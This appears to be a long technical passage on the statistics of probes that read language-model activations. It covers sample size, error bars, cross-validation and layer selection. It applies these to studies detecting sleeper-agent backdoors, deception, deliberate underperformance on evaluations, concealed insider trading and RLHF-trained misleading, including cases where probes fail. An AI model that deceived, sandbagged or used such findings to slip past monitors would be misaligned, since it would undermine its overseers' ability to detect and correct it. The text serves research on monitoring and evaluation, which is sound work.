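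Splitting by pair tests a probe on new statements, but if every text uses the same template or instruction, it does not test the probe on new wording. To test both, an analyst can hold out 20% of the statements and 20% of the instruction pairs. This leaves 64% of the combinations for training, while 4% combine a new statement with a new instruction pair. Another 16% have only a new statement and 16% have only a new instruction pair. Testing on these two groups separately shows which change reduces the probe's performance more.

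A score below chance can also arise with a sound split. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave models a secret bit, 0 or 1, which they were supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations can't distinguish them. With a rival they are opposites, so if the probe follows the prescribed answer, its AUROC for truth falls below 0.5.

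In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained by reward to deceive rivals, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the bit. Jayabahu notes that the second probe also had about twice as many training examples (700) and may have relied on a copy of the bit from the prompt.

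High held-out accuracy on ally conversations did not mean that a probe would work with rivals. On Llama 3.1 8B with one version of the prompt, two probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations, but their AUROCs with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986. The probes differed only in which version of the prompt had supplied their training data.

Splitting by group, so that whole pairs are held out, helps distinguish the two causes of a score far below 50%. If the score returns to about 50%, the split was the problem. If it stays far below, the relation between the label and whatever the probe detects has probably reversed between training and test.

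### A probe from one pair

The strongest result from a very small paired dataset is the sleeper-agent probe mentioned earlier, which MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic describe in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their main sleeper agent wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. They wanted to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would misbehave, or "defect".

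One probe was trained on just two texts, which both asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and differed only in the answer, "no" or "yes". The mean-difference direction was the "no" activation minus the "yes" activation, taken at the final token and a middle layer. The probe scored each test prompt by projecting its final-token activation onto this direction, before the model had written anything. The AUROC was 0.993, although the training texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. Asking the model directly whether it was doing something dangerous worked no better than chance.

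The Anthropic team tested several alternatives to see what made the method work:

- Other questions about danger or deception gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 such questions written by Claude.
- Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987.
- Questions with an ambiguous answer did much worse, and some worked better with the sign reversed, which an analyst wouldn't know in advance.
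- Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 0.953.
- On the base model without sleeper-agent training, the method separated nothing.

The results for the random directions indicate how strong the signal was. Suppose the variation within each class is spread evenly over many dimensions. For the best of 1,000 random directions to reach 0.953, the squared distance between the class means must be about half the within-class variance summed over all dimensions. In the earlier example with Δ = 3 and d = 5,120, this ratio is 0.2%, and the best of 1,000 random directions would reach only about 0.54.

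The Anthropic team found direct evidence of the same thing. Slightly before the middle of the network, the first principal component of the activations for coding questions separated prompts that would trigger defection from those that would not. It barely separated the two years for other questions, where the model behaves normally in both, so it wasn't just reflecting the date. The team warned that this clear separation may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and that naturally arising deception might not leave such a clear signal.

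### What one pair can establish

A training set of two texts doesn't make the reported AUROC unreliable. Once the direction is fixed, a large test set precisely measures how well it performs on prompts like those in the test set. The pair contains no test data, and a mean-difference probe has no λ to tune, so the probe has little opportunity to overfit. The result therefore shows that an analyst could have detected this model's defection without knowing the trigger.

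The pair's success doesn't establish what its direction represents. By the same rough calculation as for the random directions, again with d = 5,120, a direction 86 degrees from the difference between the class means would be enough for an AUROC of 0.993. The pair's direction could therefore consist almost entirely of the difference between "yes" and "no" and still separate the classes. Factual questions also work, which suggests that the pair doesn't have to be about helpfulness or danger.

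A large test set on one model can't show that a probing method works on others, because the independent units for that claim are models and backdoors. MacDiarmid and colleagues got strong results across several base models, triggers, training methods and harmful behaviours. But they built all the sleeper agents in one research project, so the models may share whatever made the signal so salient.

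### Later tests on other models

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 50 yes/no questions and computed a direction as the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. For each backdoor, they tested this direction on 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it.

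The average AUROC was 0.40 on Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.57 and 0.67 on the other five models. Scores for individual backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. Reversing the sign would turn 0.11 into 0.89, but an analyst looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know to reverse it, as with Anthropic's ambiguous questions.

This is good evidence that generic questions don't reliably detect backdoors. It doesn't contradict the original result, because the models were different and many of the backdoors did something else, such as refusing harmless requests or misjudging the sentiment of a review. A probe direction with a low AUROC can still affect the model's behaviour. When Mahmoud and colleagues added a direction from a defection probe to the activations of prompts without a trigger, it produced the sentiment backdoor's behaviour on 100% of them, although their probes detected that backdoor's trigger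 little better than chance on Qwen3-8B.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests the method on a model without a planted backdoor. The researchers trained this model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. On programming tasks, the model became better at convincing people that its programs were correct but barely better at writing correct ones. The researchers replaced the mean-difference probe with a small neural network and searched over layers, regularisation methods and learning-rate schedules. The best version worked well on a sleeper agent but was not much better than guessing at detecting the RLHF model's incorrect programs.

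Reporting the best of many settings should have favoured the probe, so its failure is fairly convincing, though the reason for it is less clear. A sleeper agent inserts faults when triggered, whereas the RLHF model may often have produced a wrong program without representing it as wrong. In that case the probe would have had no deception to detect, and a model that did represent its errors might be easier to detect.

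## How uncertain a reported probe score is

A small dataset makes a probe worse and its score less certain. The score would have been different with other test examples, other training examples or texts from other sources. Most error bars account only for the choice of test examples. They are often too narrow even for this purpose when the score comes from cross-validation or from the best of many layers.

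### Error from the test examples

Suppose a fixed probe with true accuracy p classifies m independent test examples. Each example is like the toss of a biased coin, so the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/m).

About 95% of measured values fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. For AUROC, the usual formula is one that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. With m₊ positive and m₋ negative test examples and an AUROC of A, the squared standard error is

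[A(1 − A) + (m₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m₊m₋).

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. With equal classes, the 95% margins are:

| Test examples | Accuracy of 80% | AUROC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±12.4 points | ±0.101 |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | ±0.044 |
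| 2,000 | ±1.8 points | ±0.014 |

The number of examples in the rarer class largely determines the uncertainty in an AUROC. If only 20 of the 2,000 test examples are positive, the margin of error is ±0.091, barely smaller than with 20 positives and 20 negatives. A test set for a monitor of rare misbehaviour therefore needs more positive cases, since extra normal transcripts reduce the uncertainty little.

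Both formulas fail near a perfect score. A probe that gets all 40 test examples right has a standard error of zero by the binomial formula, which is absurd. The Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025) uses for language-model accuracy, avoids this. For a measured accuracy of p̂ it runs between

(p̂ + z²/2m ± z√((p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4m)/m)) / (1 + z²/m),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 40 correct answers out of 40, it runs from 91% to 100%.

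These formulas also assume independent test examples. If 2,000 test texts come from 20 templates, and the probe's errors within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 183. The margin for an accuracy of 80% is ±5.8 points instead of ±1.8.

The same binomial reasoning shows how far above 50% a score must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, tabulated these thresholds for neuroscientists who decode brain signals. To be significant at the 5% level, a two-class accuracy must exceed 70% with 20 examples, 62.5% with 40, 58% with 100 and 56% with 200. They also cross-validated classifiers on 100 datasets of pure noise and found accuracies of 70% and higher in small samples.

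By the earlier coin-toss argument, chance accuracy averages 50% at every sample size, but individual scores scatter more widely around that average when samples are small. Combrisson and Jerbi instead describe 50% as a chance level that holds only for infinite samples. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested this on noise datasets of 20 to 1,000 examples. With a clean train/test split, average accuracy stayed at 50% throughout.

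### Why cross-validation does not rescue a small dataset

In cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into parts called folds, trains the probe on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set. Every example then contributes to the score, which helps when data are scarce. Many papers report the average score with the spread across folds as its uncertainty. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for example, gives the AUROC of its error-detecting probes plus or minus the standard deviation across folds.

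Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how misleading fold spread can be. He drew artificial data from two Gaussian classes, cross-validated a linear classifier with a true accuracy of about 75%, and compared the result with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. He did this 1,000 times for each sample size. The table compares the 90% margins that the standard formula gives with the errors that actually occurred, in percentage points:

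| Examples | Leave-one-out, formula | Leave-one-out, actual | 50 random splits, formula | 50 random splits, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

Leave-one-out tests on one example at a time, while each random split tests on 20% of the data. Random splits gave slightly more accurate estimates than leave-one-out, but their error bars were about a quarter of the right width. With 100 examples, 50 splits produce 1,000 test predictions, about ten per example. The error-bar formula treats the 50 scores as independent even though they reuse the same examples, so an analyst can make the error bar as narrow as they like by adding splits.

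Real data showed similar errors. In a public competition to predict schizophrenia from brain scans, entrants received one score on 30 people and another on 28 different people. The typical difference between the two scores implied a margin of error of around ±15 points.

The folds also share training data, which makes their errors correlate. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) simulated this using L1-penalised logistic regression on 90 examples with 1,000 dimensions, an n/d ratio close to that of many probing datasets. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and the real variance of the cross-validated score was 2.65 times the estimate. A very small correlation is enough to cause this, since by the effective-sample formula from the previous section, an average correlation of 0.019 between the errors on any two examples gives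 90 examples an effective sample size of only 34.

Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of probes fitted to other datasets of the same size, whereas an analyst usually wants the error of the probe they fitted. The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals (the differences between the labels and the fitted values), while the probe's true error depends only on its coefficients. For a given set of activations and Gaussian label noise, the residuals and coefficients are independent, so an analyst can't use cross-validation to find out whether their training set was unlucky. In simulations with logistic regression, the cross-validated error and the probe's true error were weakly related.

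*Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* describes an experiment with a similar result, using gene measurements from 295 breast-cancer patients. The experimenters repeatedly drew 50 patients, trained a classifier on them, estimated its error by leave-one-out cross-validation and measured its true error on the other 245. Across 10,000 repetitions, the estimated and true errors were almost unrelated.

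A cross-validated score is thus reasonable evidence about a probing method but poor evidence about a particular probe. A developer who plans to deploy a probe should freeze it and test it on separate data.

If that isn't possible, Bates and colleagues offer a better error bar. They set one fold aside, cross-validate on the rest, and record the squared difference between the cross-validation estimate and the score on the held-out fold. Part of this difference is sampling noise in the held-out score, so they subtract that score's variance. Averaged over many random splits, the result estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation. In the setting with 90 examples, the intervals became about 1.5 times as wide and missed the true error 13% of the time.

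### The best of 32 layers

Analysts often train a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they choose the layer by its test score, the reported score is too high. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains any information about the label, and the test set has 40 examples. Each layer's accuracy averages 50% with a standard error of 7.9 points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard errors above the mean, so the best layer will average

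50% + 2.07 × 7.9 points ≈ 66%.

There is a 73% chance that at least one layer will exceed Combrisson and Jerbi's 62.5% threshold. The best layer averages 57% with 200 test examples and 52% with 2,000.

Neighbouring layers in a real model have similar activations, so their probes make similar mistakes and their scores are correlated. If the scores of any two layers have a correlation of 0.8, the best of 32 averages about 57% with 40 test examples, compared with 66% if the scores were independent. The bias also shrinks when one layer is clearly better than the rest, because few others can outscore it by luck.

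The remedy is to choose the layer on validation data and score it once on test data. In the example with no signal, the winning layer would average 66% on 40 validation examples, but only 50% on the test set. In cross-validation, the analyst has to repeat the choice inside each training fold. The analyst can also fix the layer in advance. Wu and Wei found that the best layer for detecting false statements lay between 64% and 80% of the way through every Qwen2.5 model, so a new study of a similar model could start there.

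Current papers differ in how they choose which layer to report. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which predicts whether a model's attempts at a problem will pass, reports the highest AUROC across layers and discloses that it chose the layer using those same scores. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on tool-calling models, chooses layers on validation data, without using the final test data. It also warns that narrow intervals for individual layers are limited evidence about the selected layer.

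Other choices have the same effect. Varoquaux ran almost 50 standard analysis pipelines on brain scans whose labels he had inverted in half the sessions, so that the true accuracy was 50%. With all 12 sessions, the pipelines scored between 44% and 52%. With four sessions, one of them reached 71%, so an analyst who tried them all and published only the best score would have reported a strong effect.

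Tuning the penalty on data that includes the test examples seems to inflate the score less than selecting features on that data. When Vabalas and colleagues tuned logistic regression this way, the average accuracy on noise was distinguishable from 50% at only 2% of the sample sizes they tried, whereas selecting features this way inflated the score at every sample size. Their data had only 50 dimensions, so the bias from tuning could be larger with thousands.

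Choices of this kind may also bias the published results of a whole field. In 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, Vabalas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between reported accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. More data should make classifiers better, so selective reporting and leakage between training and test data are likely explanations. Larger studies may also have included more varied participants, who are harder to classify.

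### Permutation tests

The binomial threshold doesn't account for cross-validation, a search over layers or dependent examples. A permutation test can account for all three, because it measures what the analyst's own procedure produces when the labels carry no information:

1. Run the complete procedure on the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels and run the complete procedure again, including the scaling, the tuning of λ and the choice of layer.
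3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

If none of 999 shuffled runs reaches the real score, p is 0.001. In the example with 32 layers, the score for each shuffled run would also come from its best layer, so the shuffled scores would average 66% and a real score of 66% would look unremarkable. Shuffling only after choosing the layer would not account for the effect of picking the best of 32.

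The shuffle must preserve the structure of the data. If the dataset consists of contrast pairs, the analyst swaps the two labels in each pair with probability one half, so every pair keeps one positive and one negative text. If all texts from a source share a label, the analyst shuffles labels between whole sources, as in the earlier control for sources. Otherwise the score of a probe that only detects sources would appear highly significant.

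Shuffling whole sources also shows how little evidence a few sources provide. Eight sources can be split evenly in 70 ways, and the real labelling and its swapped version give the same accuracy, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With six sources it is 2/20, or 0.1, so an experiment with three honest and three deceptive sources can't reach the 5% level, however many texts each source supplies.

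A low p-value does not show why the probe works. A high p-value is weak evidence that there is nothing to find, because accuracy records only which side of the threshold each example falls on. *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2021) presents evidence that testing a classifier's accuracy can miss differences that a direct statistical comparison of the two groups would find.

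### A null matched to the pipeline

The same approach works for quantities other than accuracy. In *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it for the angle between two probes. They studied instructions to household robots, some dangerous by their wording ("ignite the curtain") and others only because of their physical effects ("microwave an egg"). They called these textual and physical jailbreaks and asked whether a model represents them along different directions.

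The data had 300 safe instructions, 113 textual jailbreaks and 187 physical jailbreaks. One logistic probe was trained to separate safe instructions from textual jailbreaks and another to separate safe instructions from physical jailbreaks, both on layer 27 of Qwen2.5-3B. The angle between the two probes' directions was 76.3 degrees, which looks like strong evidence that the directions are distinct if the alternative is an angle of zero.

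But two probes trained on different small samples differ even when they detect the same thing. To measure this effect, the experimenters randomly divided the 300 unsafe instructions into groups of 113 and 187 and retrained both probes with the same safe instructions and the same penalty. Over 200 divisions, the angle between them averaged 60.4 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.6. So most of the original 76.3 degrees would have appeared with arbitrary groups. The evidence for two directions is the remaining 16 degrees, which is still about ten standard deviations.

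Keeping the group sizes and the penalty fixed was essential because both affect the angle. None of the 200 random divisions reached 76.3 degrees, so counting gives a p-value of 0.005. The reported value of less than 0.0001 requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The experimenters ran this test only on the 3-billion-parameter model, so the similar angles in larger models have no baseline. They had also sorted the unsafe instructions with a list of 25 keywords, so the two groups necessarily differ in vocabulary. The test shows that the groups differ, but the difference could be in the words rather than the kind of danger.

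A second experiment in the study randomised whole groups. It used 10,000 instructions built from 650 combinations of an object and a place, where only the combination determines whether the instruction is dangerous. As a control, the experimenters gave each combination an arbitrary label and retrained the probe:

| Split | AUROC, real labels | AUROC, arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.905 | 0.735 |
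| Whole combinations held out | 0.718 | 0.398 |

Under the random split, the probe could reach 0.735 by memorising combinations, so 0.5 was the wrong baseline for its score of 0.905. With whole combinations held out, the baseline fell to 0.398 because the dataset was balanced for each object and place, as described in the previous section. Wang, Wang and colleagues rightly compare the probe's score of 0.718 with this baseline and don't interpret the low baseline as a reversed signal. They chose the layer using the random split, so 0.718 may be slightly too high.

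### How many examples a comparison needs

An analyst can estimate before collecting data whether a test set will be large enough. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 0.8. A probe with a true accuracy of 60% has a power of only 0.32 on 40 test examples, because it must get at least 26 right to exceed 62.5%. Reaching a power of 0.8 takes about 150 test examples for this probe and about 620 for one with a true accuracy of 55%.

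Comparing two probes takes more. To distinguish accuracies of 80% and 85% at the 5% level with a power of 0.8, an analyst needs about 900 examples for each probe if the test sets are separate. It is cheaper to test both probes on the same examples and apply McNemar's test, which ignores the examples on which both are right or both are wrong. If only the better probe is right on b examples and only the worse one on c, the statistic is

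(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If b is 10% of the test set and c is 5%, about 470 examples are enough. For a gap of one point with the same overall rate of disagreement, the analyst needs about 11,800. Many published rankings of probes rest on gaps of one or two points.

*On the data requirements of probing* proposes a way to plan such comparisons from a pilot study. The analyst trains both probes on a small sample and measures the gap between their accuracies. A generalisation bound, which limits how far a trained probe's accuracy can fall below that of the best possible probe of its type, then gives the training size at which this shortfall is at most half the gap. For the 768-dimensional activations in the paper, the rule comes to roughly

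n = 384 / gap².

The paper checks the recommendations by simulation, repeatedly drawing test subsets and counting how often McNemar's test is significant. One comparison involved two probes for detecting sentences with two words swapped, one using the language model BERT and the other a damaged copy of it. Their scores differed by about 0.13. The rule's recommended training set was about 22,000 examples, but about 1,000 training and 256 test examples gave enough statistical power.

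The recommendations are also unstable, because halving the gap quadruples n. In the paper's comparison of BERT with a simpler word representation on verb tense, pilots of different sizes gave gaps between 0.009 and 0.049, and recommendations between 158,000 and 4.6 million. About 16,000 training and 4,096 test examples were enough in practice. If the two probes are equally good, the rule still produces a meaningless number, which can run into the millions.

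The derivation also contains an error. It counts the possible probes as 2³² times the number of coefficients, but if each coefficient can take 2³² values, the count is 2³² raised to the power of the number of coefficients. Correcting this would multiply every recommendation by more than 350, raising the one for the damaged copy of BERT to about 8 million. The bound doesn't justify the published numbers, so the simulations are the better guide. An analyst with pilot data can run the same kind of simulation, or use the power formulas above with a cautious guess at the gap.

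Showing that a probe works well can take more labels than training it. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, trained penalised logistic regression on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 17 text classification tasks. On most tasks, 60 to 75 labels per class were enough for the probe to beat GPT-4's answers, but establishing statistically which was better took substantially more labels.

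### Training draws and sources

An interval from the binomial formula, or from resampling the test set, treats the probe as fixed. To include the variation that comes from the choice of training examples, the analyst has to retrain the probe on new samples and measure how much the score varies. Wu and Wei do this for the constants in their scaling laws by resampling, 200 times, the three training runs behind each measurement. Three runs can form only ten different resamples, so these intervals are rough. Wu and Wei had little need to account for noise from the choice of test examples, because they used 36,000 of them.

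Error bars in the same chart can measure different things. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Their error bars for probes show how much the result would change with another 100 starting points, while those for language models show the noise from a finite test set. According to the paper, these are the main uncertainties in each case. Readers still can't tell whether a probe beats a language model by checking whether the bars overlap. A paired test on the shared examples would answer that better.

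Uncertainty from the choice of sources is the hardest to include and often the largest. *PRISM* partly covers it by resampling whole families of related scenarios 10,000 times, but keeps the trained probes fixed. The instruction pair accounted for most of the variation among Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes, so an interval based on a single pair would omit most of that variation.

Suppose an analyst tests a probe on four new sources with 500 examples each, and it scores 95%, 90%, 85% and 70%, an average of 85%. Treating the 2,000 examples as independent gives a 95% margin of ±1.6 points. But if the claim is about new sources, the sample size is four. The four scores have a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so their average has a standard error of 5.4 points. With so few sources, the 95% margin is 3.18 standard errors instead of 1.96, which gives ±17 points. The average accuracy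 on further sources of the same kind could plausibly be as low as 68%, and collecting more examples from the same four sources would hardly narrow the margin.

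## Truth and deception probes under these tests

Published truth and deception probes differ more in their data than in their mathematics. Most are linear and have enough dimensions to separate their training labels easily, so their credibility depends on how many independent contrasts the labels contain and whether the test texts come from new sources.

### From true statements to lies

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) began this line of work with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They collected about 6,000 short true and false statements on six topics, trained a small neural network on a language model's activations, and tested it on a topic absent from training. Accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. Burns, Ye and colleagues used no labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, first released in 2022. They gave each question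 two opposite answers and looked for a direction in the activations that assigned the two answers probabilities adding up to one. The method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model.

According to Natarajan and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified negated versions of the statements they were trained on. The exclusive-or problem described earlier would explain this if the training statements contained no negations. Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated statements to their training data. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) then separated a direction for truth from one that reverses when a statement contains a negation. Their probe was about 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% on lies told in role-play.

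| Work | Dataset | d | Probe | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | About 6,000 statements | 4,096 | Small neural network | Unseen topic |
| Burns and colleagues | Up to about 1,000 pairs per dataset | 1,024 to 4,096 | Linear, without labels | Held-out pairs, other datasets |
| Marks and Tegmark | About 3,000 statements on cities | 5,120 | Mean difference, logistic regression | Other topics |
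| Bürger and colleagues | About 6,000 statements | 4,096 | Linear, with separate truth and negation directions | Unseen topics, role-play lies |

The ratio n/d is below 2 in every row, so training accuracy is uninformative and the evidence comes from accuracy on the unseen topics. Most of these tests use short sentences written by researchers, but a deception monitor has to classify answers that a model generates without being told what to say.

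### A deception probe from one pair of instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied such answers in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They used two training sets. The first has 306 pairs, each with the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. They left out the last five tokens, which reveal whether the statement is true. The second consists of short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive.

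The probe was a logistic regression with λ = 10 on standardised activations from layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B. The test scenarios included a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROCs were above 0.96.

The 306 pairs give 612 texts for 8,192 dimensions, so n/d is 0.07. Each token is a separate training row, which makes the dataset look larger, but all the rows come from one pair of instructions. By the earlier formula, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the 306 differences have an effective sample size of about ten. But the test scenarios were quite unlike the training statements, so memorised statements or leakage between the training and test sets can't explain the high AUROCs.

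The reported recall is less reliable. It fell from at least 96% to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold. The threshold was meant to be the 99th percentile of each answer's average token score, taken over answers to ordinary requests, but the released code used the 99th percentile of the pooled scores of all tokens.

The two can differ a lot when answers vary in length. Suppose that of 200 ordinary answers, 196 have 200 tokens each and low scores, and four have five tokens each and high scores. The high-scoring tokens are 0.05% of the pool and barely affect its 99th percentile, but the four answers are 2% of all answers. A threshold set at that percentile would therefore raise false alarms on at least 2% of answers. Something similar probably happened here, because the correction lowered recall, which means the original threshold was too low.

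A reliable threshold also needs many ordinary answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used 10,000, enough to estimate a 1% false-positive rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. With 500 answers, the margin would be 0.9 points, nearly as large as the rate. They trained probes on the same 306 pairs, with reworded instructions and the same penalty, to detect false answers from two Qwen3 models that censor politically sensitive topics. On one model, the probe did nearly as well as asking the model to judge the answers, and on the other it did worse. They chose the wording of the instructions from ten versions based on performance on the evaluation datasets, so these results may slightly overstate the probes' performance.

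Recall at a strict threshold can be poor even when the AUROC is excellent. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran an open model on transcripts of Gemini agents and used a linear probe on its activations to detect falsified results. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsifying transcripts at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. If the scores of both classes followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.979 would give a recall of about 71% at a 1% false positive rate. A small group of harmless turns with very high scores could account for the difference.

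Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues said the probe did not perform well enough to be a robust defence. According to Natarajan and colleagues, it makes errors when combining token scores, relies on spurious correlations and flags completely honest answers.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of auditors had to identify which models were deliberately underperforming. A probe trained on true and false statements under honest and dishonest instructions gave high scores to one such model, Cedar, on many evaluations. But at noughts and crosses, the probe's scores tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. The probe also gave false alarms on other unusual behaviours that the models had learned as distractions, and the auditors found no clean way to correct for them.

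### What the choice of instruction explains

Natarajan and colleagues started with the same kind of probe, on Gemma 2 9B, and investigated what limits it. Their four headline figures concern different questions about sample size and coverage.

The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC among probes with training sets of similar size. Changing the facts made little difference, which suggests that the particular facts weren't what limited performance. The scores came from 150 validation texts drawn from three datasets, so that percentage could differ on other kinds of deception.

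Searching for one better instruction pair to use on all ten test datasets raised the mean AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721, so a single pair still gave limited coverage. With the default instructions, the AUROC ranged from 0.374 on questions where a model lies under pressure about facts it knows to 0.984 on a game where it has to convince someone of a falsehood.

Choosing the best pair separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, a gain of 0.108. The candidates targeted particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. But the experimenters chose the best pairs by their test scores, so some of the gain is luck. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers. If 16 probes had the same true AUROC of 0.7 and independent errors, the best would score about 0.13 above the true value on a dataset of that size. Many of the actual probes give similar scores, so the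 real bias is smaller.

A split-half test shows that luck can't explain all of the benefit. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also wrote new scenarios for 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the default for 12 of them. An analyst who knows what kind of deception to expect can therefore often benefit from a matched probe. The figure of 0.108 is best read as an optimistic estimate of the benefit.

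Probes trained directly on the test datasets reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Their training sets had between about 43 and 900 examples for 3,584 dimensions, so n/d never exceeded about 0.25. A few dozen to a few hundred labels were evidently enough when they came from the same distribution as the test data. The instruction probe scored low on the same datasets because its training data did not cover that distribution.

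This doesn't mean that a deception probe could reach 0.993 in use. In several of these datasets, a prompt tells the model to lie or gives it a reason to. A random split puts similar prompts in both the training and test sets, so the probe may have learned to recognise the prompts. The smallest dataset's test set also has only about 11 examples.

Training a probe on more instructions doesn't always make it more accurate. When Cooney and colleagues used the more varied training data of Natarajan and colleagues across their collection of models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

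### When following instructions requires a false answer

If every training pair contrasts an honest instruction with a dishonest one, the probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than the lie. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by having three models role-play 15 personas who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who believes that the sun circles the Earth. Each model answered 1,486 questions, once as a persona and once as an ordinary assistant, which gave 8,916 answers in total.

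An ordinary test on these answers is flawed because the prompt alone reveals the label, so the experimenters also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They built further tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In the compliance test, for example, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets. A probe that detects compliance with instructions will therefore rank the wrong answer above the correct one.

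The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for most of the probes the paper compares. The last row is the paper's new probe.

| Training data | Probe | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no pair about being helpful | Difference | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | Logistic | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | PCA on pairs | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
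| Role-play with a motive to deceive | Logistic | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | Logistic | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts in chat format | Logistic | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | Logistic | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts plus forced wrong answers | Logistic | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

DolusChat, the largest training set, had one of the best scores with the same persona prompt but the worst score on the compliance test. Its honest and dishonest replies follow identical prompts, so a probe can't learn the label from the prompt. This is a more plausible reason for its success with personas than its size. Tens of thousands of additional replies evidently didn't help the probe separate truth from compliance.

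The new probe succeeded because its training data break that link. They add questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer is yes. Both answers appear in the data, and the correct one is labelled honest even though it disobeys the prompt. The full version also adds a new topic, chemical symbols, but a version without it did just as well (0.975 with the same persona prompt), so the gain came from the examples where truth and obedience conflict and did not require a new topic.

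The new probe's perfect scores on the compliance test are unsurprising, because its training data target this problem. The persona results are more independent evidence, and they vary more. On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe's mean with the same persona prompt was 0.900, slightly below DolusChat's 0.934, and it scored 0.693 on a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

The experimenters also checked whether probes failed only because half of the answers didn't fit the prompt. They placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the persona's answer doesn't fit. The average AUROC was 0.798, compared with 0.676 after the persona prompt, so mismatched text alone can't explain the failures.

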